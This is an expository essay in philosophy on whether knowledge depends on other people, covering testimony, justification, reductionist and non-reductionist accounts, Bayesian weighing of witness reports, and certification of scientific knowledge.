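# Does knowledge need other people? Testimony, certification and scientific consensus

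## Knowledge, justification and three kinds of dependence on others

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how knowledge depends on other people. For example, nobody remembers being born, so people learn their date of birth from their parents and later from a certificate. A registrar filled in the certificate from a hospital's record, which goes back to a midwife who looked at a clock. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that they do not know when they were born. People learn the distance to the Moon, the boiling point of mercury and their great-grandmother's name in much the same way. Philosophers call the source of such beliefs testimony, meaning any spoken or written statement from which someone else may learn that something is so.

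Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, long treated this dependence as a side issue. *Knowledge as a social kind* (De Brasi 2017) traces the neglect to René Descartes, who resolved in the seventeenth century to set aside his teachers and books and be his own guide. This led to epistemic individualism, roughly the view that nothing outside a person's own thinking bears on whether that person knows something. According to *Social Aspects of Scientific Knowledge* (Niiniluoto 2020), work under the name of social epistemology began in earnest only in 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) sorts the philosophers who have since written about science into those who keep the standard account of knowledge and add to it, and those who think knowledge is fundamentally social and want the account rebuilt.

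### The standard account and the problem of luck

The standard account sets three conditions for a person S to know a proposition p. Each is necessary, and together they are enough:

1. The proposition is true.
2. S believes it.
3. S's belief is justified.

Philosophers call this the traditional analysis, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) treats the label as something of a fiction, because the analysis was spelled out largely by its twentieth-century critics.

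Truth is on the list because nobody can know a falsehood. A schoolchild who is sure that 84 is a prime number does not know it. But something can be true without anyone having established it. A coin that rolls under a cupboard has landed heads or tails whether or not anyone ever looks. Belief here means settled conviction. Justification is whatever makes a belief well founded rather than a lucky guess. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if they turn out to be right.

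When epistemologists call a belief "justified", they usually mean only that it has adequate support. In ordinary speech, people justify a belief by defending it to somebody. If knowledge required that kind of defence, it would need other people by definition, and there would be little left to argue about. But most people know that five plus five equals ten, even though they have never defended that belief and wouldn't know how to if asked.

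The three conditions are not quite enough for knowledge. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who reads the time off a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave the problem its modern form, and one of his two cases involves testimony. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president assures Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realising it. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it. Philosophers have proposed further conditions to rule out this sort of luck, but none is generally accepted.

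When a belief has passed through several people, luck can enter at any step. Suppose a clerk fills in the date of birth on a baby's certificate from another baby's file, and the two babies happen to share a birthday. Someone who relies only on that certificate has a true and well-supported belief about the date but, on the usual view, does not know it.

### Where justification comes from, and what removes it

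Suppose two adults each hold a passport that gives the correct date of birth. One passport comes from a country with careful registrars. The other comes from a country where clerks usually make up the dates, but this time they guessed correctly. Neither adult suspects the difference.

Internalists would call the two beliefs equally justified. They hold that justification depends entirely on what is within the believer's own perspective, which many of them take to be the reasons a person can find by reflection, and so could give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* expresses this as the claim that if two thinkers are internal duplicates, the same beliefs are justified for both.

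Reliabilists would distinguish between the two adults. On the theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation do not. The share of true beliefs need not reach 100 per cent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that it presumably has to be well above half.

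Both views face difficult cases. Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judged the belief unjustified despite the reliability of its source. Some reliabilists reply that people judge such cases by comparing them with processes they already trust or distrust, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones they distrust. Amia Srinivasan's example challenges the opposing view. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes home from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, but cannot say why. He is racist, and she had registered subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows he is racist, although she has no reasons to offer.

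For testimony, the two views differ on how far other people's conduct can affect the standing of one's beliefs. An internalist counts the midwife's care only so far as the believer has some reason to think that midwives are careful. A reliabilist can treat the belief-forming process as extending across several people, starting with the midwife's glance at the clock. Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, cites Sanford Goldberg for a similar view, that belief-forming processes in other members of a community can affect whether a person knows something.

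A belief can also lose its justification. Someone who takes a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" has good reason to believe it is sugar, until they taste their coffee and discover salt. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) uses this example to introduce defeaters, which are information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. Some philosophers extend the word to facts that the believer has never come across. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains that such a fact leaves the belief reasonable but prevents it from being knowledge, because anyone who learned the fact would no longer be justified in holding the belief.

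Gilbert Harman offered a case in which other people's information prevents someone from knowing something. An assassin kills a political leader, and a reporter who saw it files an accurate story. Jill reads the story and believes it. Before she read it, the leader's supporters had falsely announced on national television that the bullet killed someone else, but Jill missed the broadcast. Harman concluded that she does not know the leader is dead, and some philosophers attribute this to how widely her society has absorbed the contrary report.

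Not every lie has this effect. In an older case, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, while Tom's mother, a compulsive liar, tells people that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. There is no twin, and most people intuitively judge that the witness knows who stole the book. If the mother had told her story in public, those who follow Harman would apparently have to say that the witness did not know. If they are right, what other people have heard can prevent a person from knowing something even when their own source was excellent. This does not mean that nobody knows anything until the community has agreed.

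### Three claims about dependence

The claim that knowledge depends on other people can mean any of three things, and people often use an argument for one as if it supported another.

The causal claim is that people learn most things from others. Nobody seriously disputes it, and it shows rather little. A pupil may learn Pythagoras's theorem from a teacher, later work through the proof, and from then on believe the theorem because of the proof. Miller distinguishes enabling conditions, which have to be in place before anyone can come to know something, from conditions that are part of knowing it. The teacher's help in this example is an enabling condition.

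The evidential claim is that many of our beliefs are justified by evidence that other people have and we do not. John Hardwig argued for this in 1985 using the example of large experiments in particle physics. One member of the team understands a piece of the apparatus, another can carry out a certain calculation, a third can make a certain measurement, and none of them can assess the others' work. The team arrives at a figure, such as a particle's decay rate, but no member fully understands the evidence for it. Each relies on the others for evidence that he or she does not have and could not assess, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. Hardwig saw two ways to describe the result, though he was comfortable with neither. Either the team knows the figure and no member does, or a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence.

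De Brasi points out that people rely on others not only to tell them things but also to vet and correct the procedures that everyone uses. For example, the midwife who trusts the clock on the wall relies on the person whose job is to keep it accurate.

The constitutive claim is much stronger. On this view, acceptance by others is part of what makes a belief knowledge, so a belief without it is not knowledge, however good the evidence. This acceptance is usually certification, meaning acceptance by the people or institutions entitled to declare a claim established. The midwife was in the room and looked at the clock, so on the traditional analysis she knows the date of birth before she writes anything down. A defender of the constitutive claim has to say either that she does not know it yet, or that her community has in some sense already accepted her way of finding out.

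Hardwig's example of the physicists does not by itself support the constitutive claim. The physicists depend on their colleagues for evidence, but nothing in the example requires their colleagues' approval. Some formulations cover both kinds of dependence, which makes the difference easy to miss. Miller defends an Epistemic Dependence Thesis, on which whether a person knows something may depend on what other members of the community, or the community itself, possess or have undergone. This might include evidence, shared standards and critical scrutiny. Someone persuaded by Hardwig can accept the thesis because knowledge can depend on other people's evidence, and still reject every version of it that mentions standards or scrutiny.

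The supporting arguments divide in the same way. One argument that Miller collects is that the evidence for some scientific claims is too vast for any individual to review, which concerns where the evidence is. Another is that individuals cannot rid themselves of all their biases without criticism from others. This supports the constitutive claim only if we add the premise that a belief that happens to be free of bias and rests on good evidence is still not knowledge until other people have tested it.

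### What a person knows and what science knows

A second confusion is about who or what knows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that geologists know how the Himalayas formed. This sentence describes the state of a discipline, so it can be true even if not every geologist could explain how the Himalayas formed and a few had the story wrong.

Niiniluoto calls this public kind of knowledge institutional and defines it as follows: a proposition p is part of scientific knowledge at time t if and only if the scientific community, at t, accepts p as true. The definition mentions no individual S and is relative to a time. It replaces belief with acceptance by the community, and it requires only that p be accepted as true, not that p be true. Not everyone in the community has to examine p. Niiniluoto borrows a model from Raimo Tuomela in which a small group of "operative"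 members forms the view and the rest go along on their authority. Because agreement alone would count too much as knowledge, he also requires that the community have tested p by the critical methods of science and found it the best hypothesis available.

Personal knowledge can exist without public knowledge, and vice versa. A chemist who finishes a decisive experiment may know the result that night, but it does not become part of chemistry's public knowledge until her colleagues have read and accepted her paper. Physicists in 1850 accepted Newton's mechanics as true, so by Niiniluoto's definition it belonged to the scientific knowledge of the day. Strictly speaking, though, it is false, so on the traditional analysis nobody has ever known it. Alexander Bird goes further and holds that a community can know something that none of its members knows. His main example, according to *Are philosophers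 functionally integrated enough to socially know?* (2025), is the community of semiconductor physicists.

Some disputes in this field come from confusing public knowledge with what an individual knows. When Steve Fuller launched the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1987, he assumed that a claim needs certification by a suitable group "before passing as knowledge". This is close to a truism about public knowledge, since whether a claim passes as knowledge depends on how others treat it. But it is a radical thesis about what the chemist knows on the night of her experiment, and needs a separate argument.

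The same slide between the two kinds of knowledge can happen with Newton's mechanics. Miller observes that scientists still count it as part of scientific knowledge because it is a good enough approximation for many purposes, and he takes this as a reason to relax the truth condition. It is a reason if one definition has to cover both kinds of knowledge. A defender of the traditional analysis can answer that physicists personally know something true, namely that Newton's equations are very accurate for large, slow objects.

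Miller's most vivid example is the warning label that California law requires on certain products, stating that they contain chemicals "known to the State of California to cause cancer". He imagines that California lists a substance after one sound study in rats, while Montana requires two studies in different animals. It may then be known in California, but not in Montana, that the substance causes cancer, even though the evidence is the same. This is hardly puzzling for public knowledge, since the two states have set different standards for declaring something established. It is harder to believe that a toxicologist could gain this knowledge by moving from Montana to California with the same data. Miller argues separately that the amount of evidence knowledge requires depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be, but the label by itself supports only a claim about public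 knowledge.

Miller deliberately ties the two together, at least for science. He holds that an individual has scientific knowledge only if the claim is justified by the community's evidential standards, whatever evidence the individual has. But a claim can meet those standards before the community has examined it, as the chemist's result may do on the first night.

Most views fall into four positions. Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to think a speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. In Martin Kusch's communitarian epistemology, knowledge is a social status that a community grants. In Helen Longino's critical contextual empiricism, claims become knowledge by surviving criticism in a suitably organised community.

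## Testimony as evidence that the hearer must weigh

Reductionists treat a statement as evidence, much like a thermometer reading. A doctor can infer a fever from the reading only because she has reason to think that the thermometer works. Similarly, someone on a platform who hears "the last train has gone" should leave only if they have some grounds for thinking that the speaker knows the timetable and is being honest. Because people lie and make honest mistakes, a hearer who believed everything would acquire false beliefs along with true ones and have no way to tell them apart. The position is individualist because the hearer has to judge what the evidence is worth, even though other people supply it.

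Paul Faulkner argues that testimony calls for more caution than perception does, because people, unlike the objects we perceive, can lie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* gives the reply that people can also deceive us through perception, for instance with fake objects. The possibility of deceit may therefore not distinguish testimony from perception, but reductionists hold that a responsible hearer will consider it.

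### Locke and Hume on believing witnesses

In the chapter "Of Probability" in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke compares two people who believe that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One has followed the proof and knows it. The other has taken a mathematician's word for it and has only a probable opinion, based on the mathematician's habit of telling the truth. By this standard, hardly anyone knows their own date of birth, because people learn it from others. Modern reductionists generally accept that people can gain knowledge from what others tell them, but still hold that the hearer has to weigh the testimony.

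Locke says the hearer should weigh the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, whether the account is consistent, and whether anyone contradicts it. The hearer should also compare the account with his own experience, but this can mislead him. In Locke's example, a Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but now he was sure the man was lying.

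Locke does not count other people's opinions as evidence. If they were evidence, he says, people would have reason to be "Heathens in Japan, Mahometans in Turkey", and Lutherans in Sweden. A witness vouches for something he has observed, while an opinion may have no basis. The distinction is harder to draw than this suggests, because the mathematician in Locke's own example has not observed anything either. His word is evidence because he has worked through the proof. Whether a speaker's word is evidence seems to depend on how he came to believe what he says, and people can form opinions in reliable ways too.

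Half a century later David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), traced all trust in witnesses to experience. People expect testimony to be true, just as they expect fire to burn, because that is what they have usually found. Experience has taught them that memory is fairly dependable, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that liars feel ashamed when caught. Without that experience, he thought, nobody would trust what others say at all. Experience also teaches people to be suspicious when witnesses are few, contradict each other, have something to gain, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently.

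When a good witness reports something very unusual, the hearer's experience of witnesses conflicts with his experience of the world, and he must weigh one against the other. Hume used this idea to argue against belief in miracles, but it applies to any surprising report. He held that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although the reports were true.

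### What one report is worth, and what a second adds

Hume wrote of subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger. Probability theory now offers a better method, Bayes's theorem, which is a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that snow falls in a certain town on one day in 1,000. A resident reports every day on whether it has snowed, and is right 99 per cent of the time, on snowy days and dry days alike. Today the resident reports snow. If E is the event that it snowed and R is the report, then:

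P(E given R) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

In 100,000 days there will be about 100 with snow, and the resident will correctly report 99 of them. On the other 99,900 days the resident will mistakenly report snow 999 times. So only 99 of the 1,098 reports of snow are true, or about 9 per cent. A report of snow makes snow about ninety times more probable than it was before, but the report is still probably false.

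Now a second, equally accurate resident also reports snow. If the two residents' mistakes are independent, the second will confirm about 98 of the 99 true reports but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. Snow fell on 98 of those 108 days, so the probability rises to about 0.91. A third independent report would raise it to about 0.999.

If the second resident repeats the first one's report without looking outside, the second report adds no evidence. It accompanies all 1,098 of the first resident's reports, true and false, so the probability stays at 0.09. Even partial copying greatly weakens the second report as evidence. If the second resident copies the first on half of all days, and the hearer cannot tell which, two reports of snow raise the probability to only about 0.16.

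So a hearer needs to know where speakers got their information, as well as how accurate they are. A person's birth certificate, passport and school record may all give the same date, but if they all go back to one entry by a midwife, their agreement is no evidence that the midwife wrote down the right day. Locke made this point by citing a rule of English law that a court would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of the copy. He concluded that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". Retelling can also lose information. If the report of snow passes through ten people, counting the resident, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reversing it, the report raises the probability of snow only to about 0.01.

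Independence can make up for unreliable witnesses. Eighteen residents who are each right only 60 per cent of the time would together make snow more likely than not, provided that all eighteen reported it and none had influenced another. Such independence is hard to achieve in practice. For example, thousands of people describe being abducted by similar-looking aliens, but they may have watched similar television programmes.

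A single report of an improbable event can be believable. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, pointed out that people rightly believe a newspaper when it prints the winning number in a lottery. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper is right 99 per cent of the time. Before the report, the chance that this number had won was one in a million. Afterwards it is 0.99, provided that an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong numbers. Errors are spread over 999,999 wrong numbers, so a false report of this particular one is very rare. In the snow example, by contrast, every mistake about a dry day produces the same false report. The hearer therefore has to ask how likely this particular report would be if it were untrue.

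### Global and local reductionism

The calculations took the witness's accuracy as given, but a real hearer has to get it from somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism by two conditions. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer:

1. has positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and these reasons do not themselves rest ultimately on testimony;
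2. has no outstanding defeater that indicates that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

This view is called reductionism because it holds that justification by testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone has spoken, remembers whether similar statements turned out to be true, and infers that this one is probably true.

Global reductionists hold that the hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this matter and on this occasion. Hume's text contains elements of both views, since he appeals to the truthfulness of people in general but also says that the strength of testimony varies with the kind of report.

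Elizabeth Fricker is the main modern defender of the local view. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) attacks the idea that hearers may presume any speaker trustworthy without assessing them. She calls this idea "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Her basic reason is that on many subjects a good share of what people say is false, so someone's saying a thing is not enough to justify believing it.

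Fricker defines trustworthiness narrowly, as a matter of the particular utterance. A speaker is trustworthy about it if she is sincere and competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Someone can meet this standard on one occasion without being reliable in general. A man who is notoriously inaccurate about many things can still be right about what he had for breakfast, and a normally careful woman may be unreliable about her own divorce. Fricker also separates the speaker's trustworthiness from how likely the claim was beforehand, just as the 99 per cent is separate from the one day in 1,000 in the snow calculation.

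She asks hearers to stay alert to signs of dishonesty or error, not to investigate everyone they meet. They usually do this without noticing, and if challenged they may be able to say no more than "Well, she seemed perfectly normal". If they find no such signs, they may assume that even a stranger is sincere, and competent about everyday matters such as the stranger's own name or the objects in front of them both. For subjects on which people are often wrong, hearers need specific information about the speaker. In her view, these defaults are justified because people are in fact mostly sincere and mostly right about everyday matters. Hearers would not be entitled to them in a community where that was not so.

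### Checking testimony by testimony

C. A. J. Coady objects that nobody can gather the evidence that global reductionism requires. To check what Alice says, a hearer may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable, and then rely on Alice, Bill or a fourth person to check Carly. Hearers can sometimes look for themselves, but no one has the time or the means to confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. And someone who has confirmed hundreds of reports about the weather and the location of shops has still not learned much about how reliable biochemists are.

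Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless but argues that it is unnecessary. The hearer only has to decide whether to believe this speaker now, and can often do so without circular reasoning. If a friend has announced a new puppy several times over the years, and the hearer saw the puppy each time, the hearer has first-hand evidence for trusting the friend.

This answers the objection for puppies, but the objection is harder to answer for biochemistry. Most people's reasons for trusting a biochemist, such as her university post and her publications, come from what others have told them. Fricker can allow this, because she counts a check on a speaker as non-circular if it does not rely on that speaker's own testimony. Hearers can draw on everything else they believe, including what they learned from other people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's first condition rules that out, since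 it requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. Fricker makes a good case that hearers can and should have reasons for trusting particular speakers, but she does not try to show that all those reasons can be traced back to the hearer's own observations. Anyone who takes reductionism to require this still has to answer Coady's objection.

Agreement between speakers can partly make up for not knowing how reliable each one is. Suppose a visitor asks two strangers, in different parts of town, when the bridge was built, and both say 1743. The visitor has no record of either stranger's accuracy, but two people who were guessing or making things up would be very unlikely to name the same year. They may, however, both have read it on the same plaque. An ordinary reader has no idea how many independent sources there are for most of what is in textbooks.

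### Young children and helpful strangers

A three-year-old whose parent says there is milk in the fridge seems to learn that there is. But three-year-olds have not lived long enough to assess their parents' reliability, so reductionism appears to imply that they learn nothing from being told. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, took children's trust as a sign that nature gives people a right to trust. Fricker describes small children as "simple trusters", who do not yet grasp that what someone says might be false. She suggests that anyone who finds her theory too hard on children may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires a justification one can give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her later work requires positive reasons only from adults.

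The exemption for children is plausible, but it raises a problem for the reductionist. If a child can gain knowledge by trusting, then testimony can yield knowledge without the hearer's having reasons, and the reductionist has to explain why adults can't gain knowledge in the same way. Perhaps the best answer is that adults, unlike the child, know that people lie and make mistakes, so an adult who believes a stranger unthinkingly is ignoring something she knows.

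A tourist in a new country asks a passer-by for directions, and the passer-by says that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Most people would say that the tourist is justified in believing this, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by or about local habits of honesty. Tim Kenyon, defending local reductionism, replies that the tourist has more information than this description suggests, because some of it comes from the setting. For example, a passer-by usually has nothing to gain by misdirecting a tourist, and someone who did not know the way could easily say so.

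This is a fair reply, but if such thin reasons are enough, local reductionism is hard to distinguish from the view that hearers may trust by default. Fricker answers that the tourist must monitor the speaker throughout and would notice if something were wrong. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that non-reductionists can require this sensitivity too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, at first glance, the remaining dispute is mostly about which view deserves which label.

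Reductionism is more plausible in other cases. *On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce 2022) discusses a detective who questions an uncooperative witness and a recruiter who hears a job applicant describe past employment. Neither should simply take the speaker's word. John Greco proposed that hearers need evidence when they bring new information into a community, as the detective does, but not when they receive what the community already knows, as a pupil does from a teacher. Croce objects that whether a hearer needs evidence then depends on where one draws the community's boundary. If the community is a city that includes both the witness and the detective, the information was already in it before the interview. Croce thinks that reductionists and their opponents can each account for all the ordinary cases without Greco's distinction.

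### How well people detect lies

Fricker relies on hearers to notice insincerity, which she says very often shows in a speaker's manner. Psychologists who study deception have cast doubt on this. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) concludes from their research that hearers who monitor speakers form beliefs no more reliably than hearers who trust blindly. Other philosophers and psychologists, including Dan Sperber and Paul Harris, have drawn more favourable conclusions from the empirical work.

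Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of speakers are sincere, and that 60 per cent of sincere speakers and 50 per cent of liars strike a hearer as honest. If a speaker strikes the hearer as honest, the probability that the speaker is sincere rises from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent. The hearer is right to trust the speaker, but almost entirely because most speakers are sincere rather than because of the speaker's manner.

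This is a problem for the part of Fricker's account that requires monitoring for insincerity. It weakens her default in favour of sincerity less, because that default rests on how people generally behave. Hearers can also check testimony without reading faces, by looking for contradictions, asking who stands to gain, and finding out whether the speaker was in a position to know. Locke or Hume recommended each of these checks. But they take effort and information, and people make few of them in most conversations. If justification required them every time, people would have far less of it than they suppose.

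### What an isolated knower would lack

If testimony is evidence for the hearer to weigh, someone with nobody to talk to has less evidence but lacks nothing that knowledge requires. A castaway who has recorded the tides for a year can know when the next high tide will come. A second castaway who arrives with separate records gives the first a useful check on something the first already knew.

In the snow example, a second independent report raised the probability from 0.09 to 0.91, which suggests how much an isolated person might miss. A castaway who misreads a tide mark may misread it again for the same reason, so checking it again in the same way may add little, like the second resident's copied report. But the castaway can use a different method, such as predicting the tides from the phases of the Moon. On this view, other people are valuable because their errors are often independent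 of one's own, and instruments can sometimes provide the same independence.

Fricker adds that everyone acquires a language and a shared picture of the world by first trusting others without question, so a person alone from birth might never have formed the concept of a tide table. In Miller's terms, that person would lack an enabling condition, which gives no reason to deny that the adult castaway knows about the tides.

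## Trust as a basic source of knowledge

Non-reductionists hold that testimony is a basic source of justification, like perception and memory, and does not have to be built up out of them. Nobody has to prove that their eyesight is reliable before believing what they see. Such a proof would be hard to give, because checking one's eyes means looking at something or asking somebody who has looked. Someone who sees a cup on a table may believe it is there unless something suggests a trick. Non-reductionists hold that people may treat what others tell them in much the same way. They drop the reductionist's demand for positive reasons and keep only the condition about defeaters.

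### Reid's comparison with perception

Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), worked out the comparison in detail. In perception, he thought, a sensation serves as a sign of something else. A certain feeling in the fingertips makes a person believe, without any reasoning, that the table is hard. People grasp just as immediately that a certain facial expression means anger. They have to learn other signs, as a sailor learns to judge a ship's tonnage by eye and a child learns which sounds stand for which things. But once they have learned a sign, belief follows just as directly.

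Reid argued that nature has given human beings two complementary tendencies. The principle of veracity is a tendency to say what one thinks. Even the greatest liars, he claimed, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what people say. As evidence for this second principle, he pointed out that children believe nearly everything they are told and become choosier as they encounter lies. If people learned to trust from experience, as Hume held, small children would trust least and experienced adults most.

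This is a good objection to Hume's account of where trust comes from. It is a weaker objection to the claim that trust needs support from experience to be justified, since a natural tendency can still lead people astray. Gamblers, for example, naturally expect tails after a run of heads. Reid therefore needs the principle of veracity as well. If people mostly say what they think, and mostly think what is true, then believing them usually produces true beliefs. A reliabilist can call those beliefs justified even if the hearer has no reasons to give.

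On Reid's view, the castaway is rather like someone who lacks one of the senses. He has one fewer source of knowledge, but he can still know what he sees and remembers.

### Whether most reports could be false

Reid thought that nature made people truthful. In *Testimony* (1992), Coady tried to show that they could hardly have been otherwise. Reductionists assume that one could compare reports with the facts and find that testimony is unreliable. To test this assumption, Coady imagines Martians whose reports have no connection with how things are. They say their supposed word for "tree" as often when no trees are around as when some are. A visitor could never establish that these reports were false, because the visitor could never work out what they meant, and Martian children could not learn the language. Coady concludes that anyone who understands reports well enough to test them must already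 live among people whose reports are largely true.

Donald Davidson made a similar claim about belief. O'Brien explains in *Gullible Yet Intelligible* that Davidson held we can interpret another person only if we assume that most of her beliefs about the world are true. This does not quite establish Coady's conclusion, because someone with true beliefs can lie about them.

Coady's argument shows that reports must have some connection with the facts, but the connection can be weaker than he suggests. Suppose a child hears adults say "that's a rabbit" a hundred times. They are pointing at a rabbit 30 times, and the other 70 are spread evenly over nineteen other things, about four times each. The child could still work out that "rabbit" means rabbit, although 70 per cent of the statements were false. Children also learn words mainly from talk about things they can see, so the argument gives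 little assurance that testimony about biochemistry is reliable.

### Burge on what reason entitles a hearer to believe

Tyler Burge tried to derive the right to trust what others say from the nature of reason, without relying on facts about human behaviour. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) sets out Burge's argument for what he calls the Acceptance Principle, that a person may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. If a stranger says she grew up in Spokane, the hearer may simply believe her. Burge calls this right an entitlement, and a person can have it without being able to say what it rests on.

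His argument has two steps and a conclusion:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign that it came from a rational being.
2. A rational being is a likely source of truth, because being rational involves forming beliefs reliably and correcting mistakes.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

A rational person, however, may have excellent reasons to lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests. A liar may serve his own interests, but he acts against that function and so is not fully rational. Burge thinks a hearer may presume that a speaker is fully rational unless there are signs otherwise.

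Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but not Burge's derivation of it, because a thing can have a function that it usually fails to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but hardly any do. A rabbit's alarm response may be triggered mostly by false alarms and still save enough rabbits to be worth having. So even if presenting truth to others is a function of reason, it does not follow that people usually do it. Graham also points out that much testimony reports what the speaker has perceived, and that Burge himself later gave up the view that perception must by its nature be reliable. These objections seem right, and they leave non-reductionists with something closer to Reid's position, on which hearers may trust speakers because people are in fact mostly truthful.

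### The charge of gullibility

Fricker said that a general right to trust testimony would be a charter for the gullible. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone on her way home from work sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no evidence against the report, but she has no idea whether these aliens tell the truth, whether the notebook is a diary or a novel, or whether their words mean what the English words mean. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe the notebook, and so that the absence of defeaters (reasons to doubt a report) is not enough to justify believing it.

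A non-reductionist can answer that the finder does have defeaters. Tigers live on Earth, and no one would expect visitors from another planet to write in English, so she should wonder whether she has understood. Followers of Reid can add that the right to trust depends on how human beings behave and does not cover aliens. Burge cannot easily add this, because his argument is meant to cover every rational being, including, as Graham remarks, a Martian or an intelligent blob. But Burge could still say that the finder has good reason to think conditions are abnormal.

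These answers bring the two sides closer together than either might like. If knowing nothing about aliens is a reason to doubt them, knowing something about humans seems to be part of what makes it reasonable to believe a human stranger, which is roughly what local reductionists say. On Lackey's own view, which lies in between, the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable. All three views have the same implication for an adult asking for directions, but they differ over a very young child, who knows almost nothing about how people behave.

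Non-reductionists also need to explain what counts as a reason for doubt, because trusting others unless there are grounds for suspicion will work badly if people are suspicious of the wrong speakers. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, the historian Steven Shapin found that members of the Royal Society in seventeenth-century England decided what to believe largely by what kind of person was speaking, and that they trusted gentlemen.

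### Giving one's word

So far we have treated the speaker as a more or less reliable source of information. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this leaves out what is distinctive about being told something. Moran uses a contrast from Paul Grice. A man who comes across a photograph of his wife embracing someone has evidence of an affair, even if nobody meant him to find it. A drawing of the same scene gives him a reason to believe in the affair only if he takes the person who drew it to be telling him something. On the assurance view, speakers who tell people things are giving their word. The hearer has a reason to believe what they say because they take responsibility for its truth.

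Hinchman defines telling as speaking with the intention that the hearer gain a reason for belief, recognise that intention, and gain the reason by recognising it. Defenders of the view conclude that an assurance is not evidence, because nobody can give an assurance by accident. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop, by contrast, is evidence that someone was there, whatever that person intended.

The view does capture a difference between being told something and overhearing it. If a friend says that the shop is open and it turns out to be shut, the person she told can complain that she let him down, but an eavesdropper who made the same trip cannot. But Lackey uses the eavesdropper to argue against the view. If the eavesdropper knows the friend equally well and is just as good at judging testimony, both listeners seem equally justified in believing that the shop is open, although only one received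 an assurance.

Taking responsibility for a claim does not make a speaker reliable. A careless speaker may gladly vouch for a train time he has misremembered, and a careful one may refuse to vouch for the correct time. In the snow example, a resident who is right 99 per cent of the time would be no more accurate if he solemnly gave his word. People often take more care when they can be blamed for mistakes, but then the assurance supports the belief because it is evidence of care, and an eavesdropper can use that evidence too. The assurance view seems to explain what speakers owe to hearers better than it explains justification.

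### Whether a speaker must know what she teaches

Many philosophers have thought that testimony passes knowledge on as memory does. On the transmission view, a hearer cannot learn from a speaker what the speaker does not know, just as a person cannot remember what she never knew. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's description of such processes as "purely preservative", meaning that they keep a belief available for later use, or for use by others, and add nothing to its justification.

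Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her pupils believe her. If the claim is true, the pupils seem to know it, even though Stella does not because she does not believe it. So a hearer can apparently gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it.

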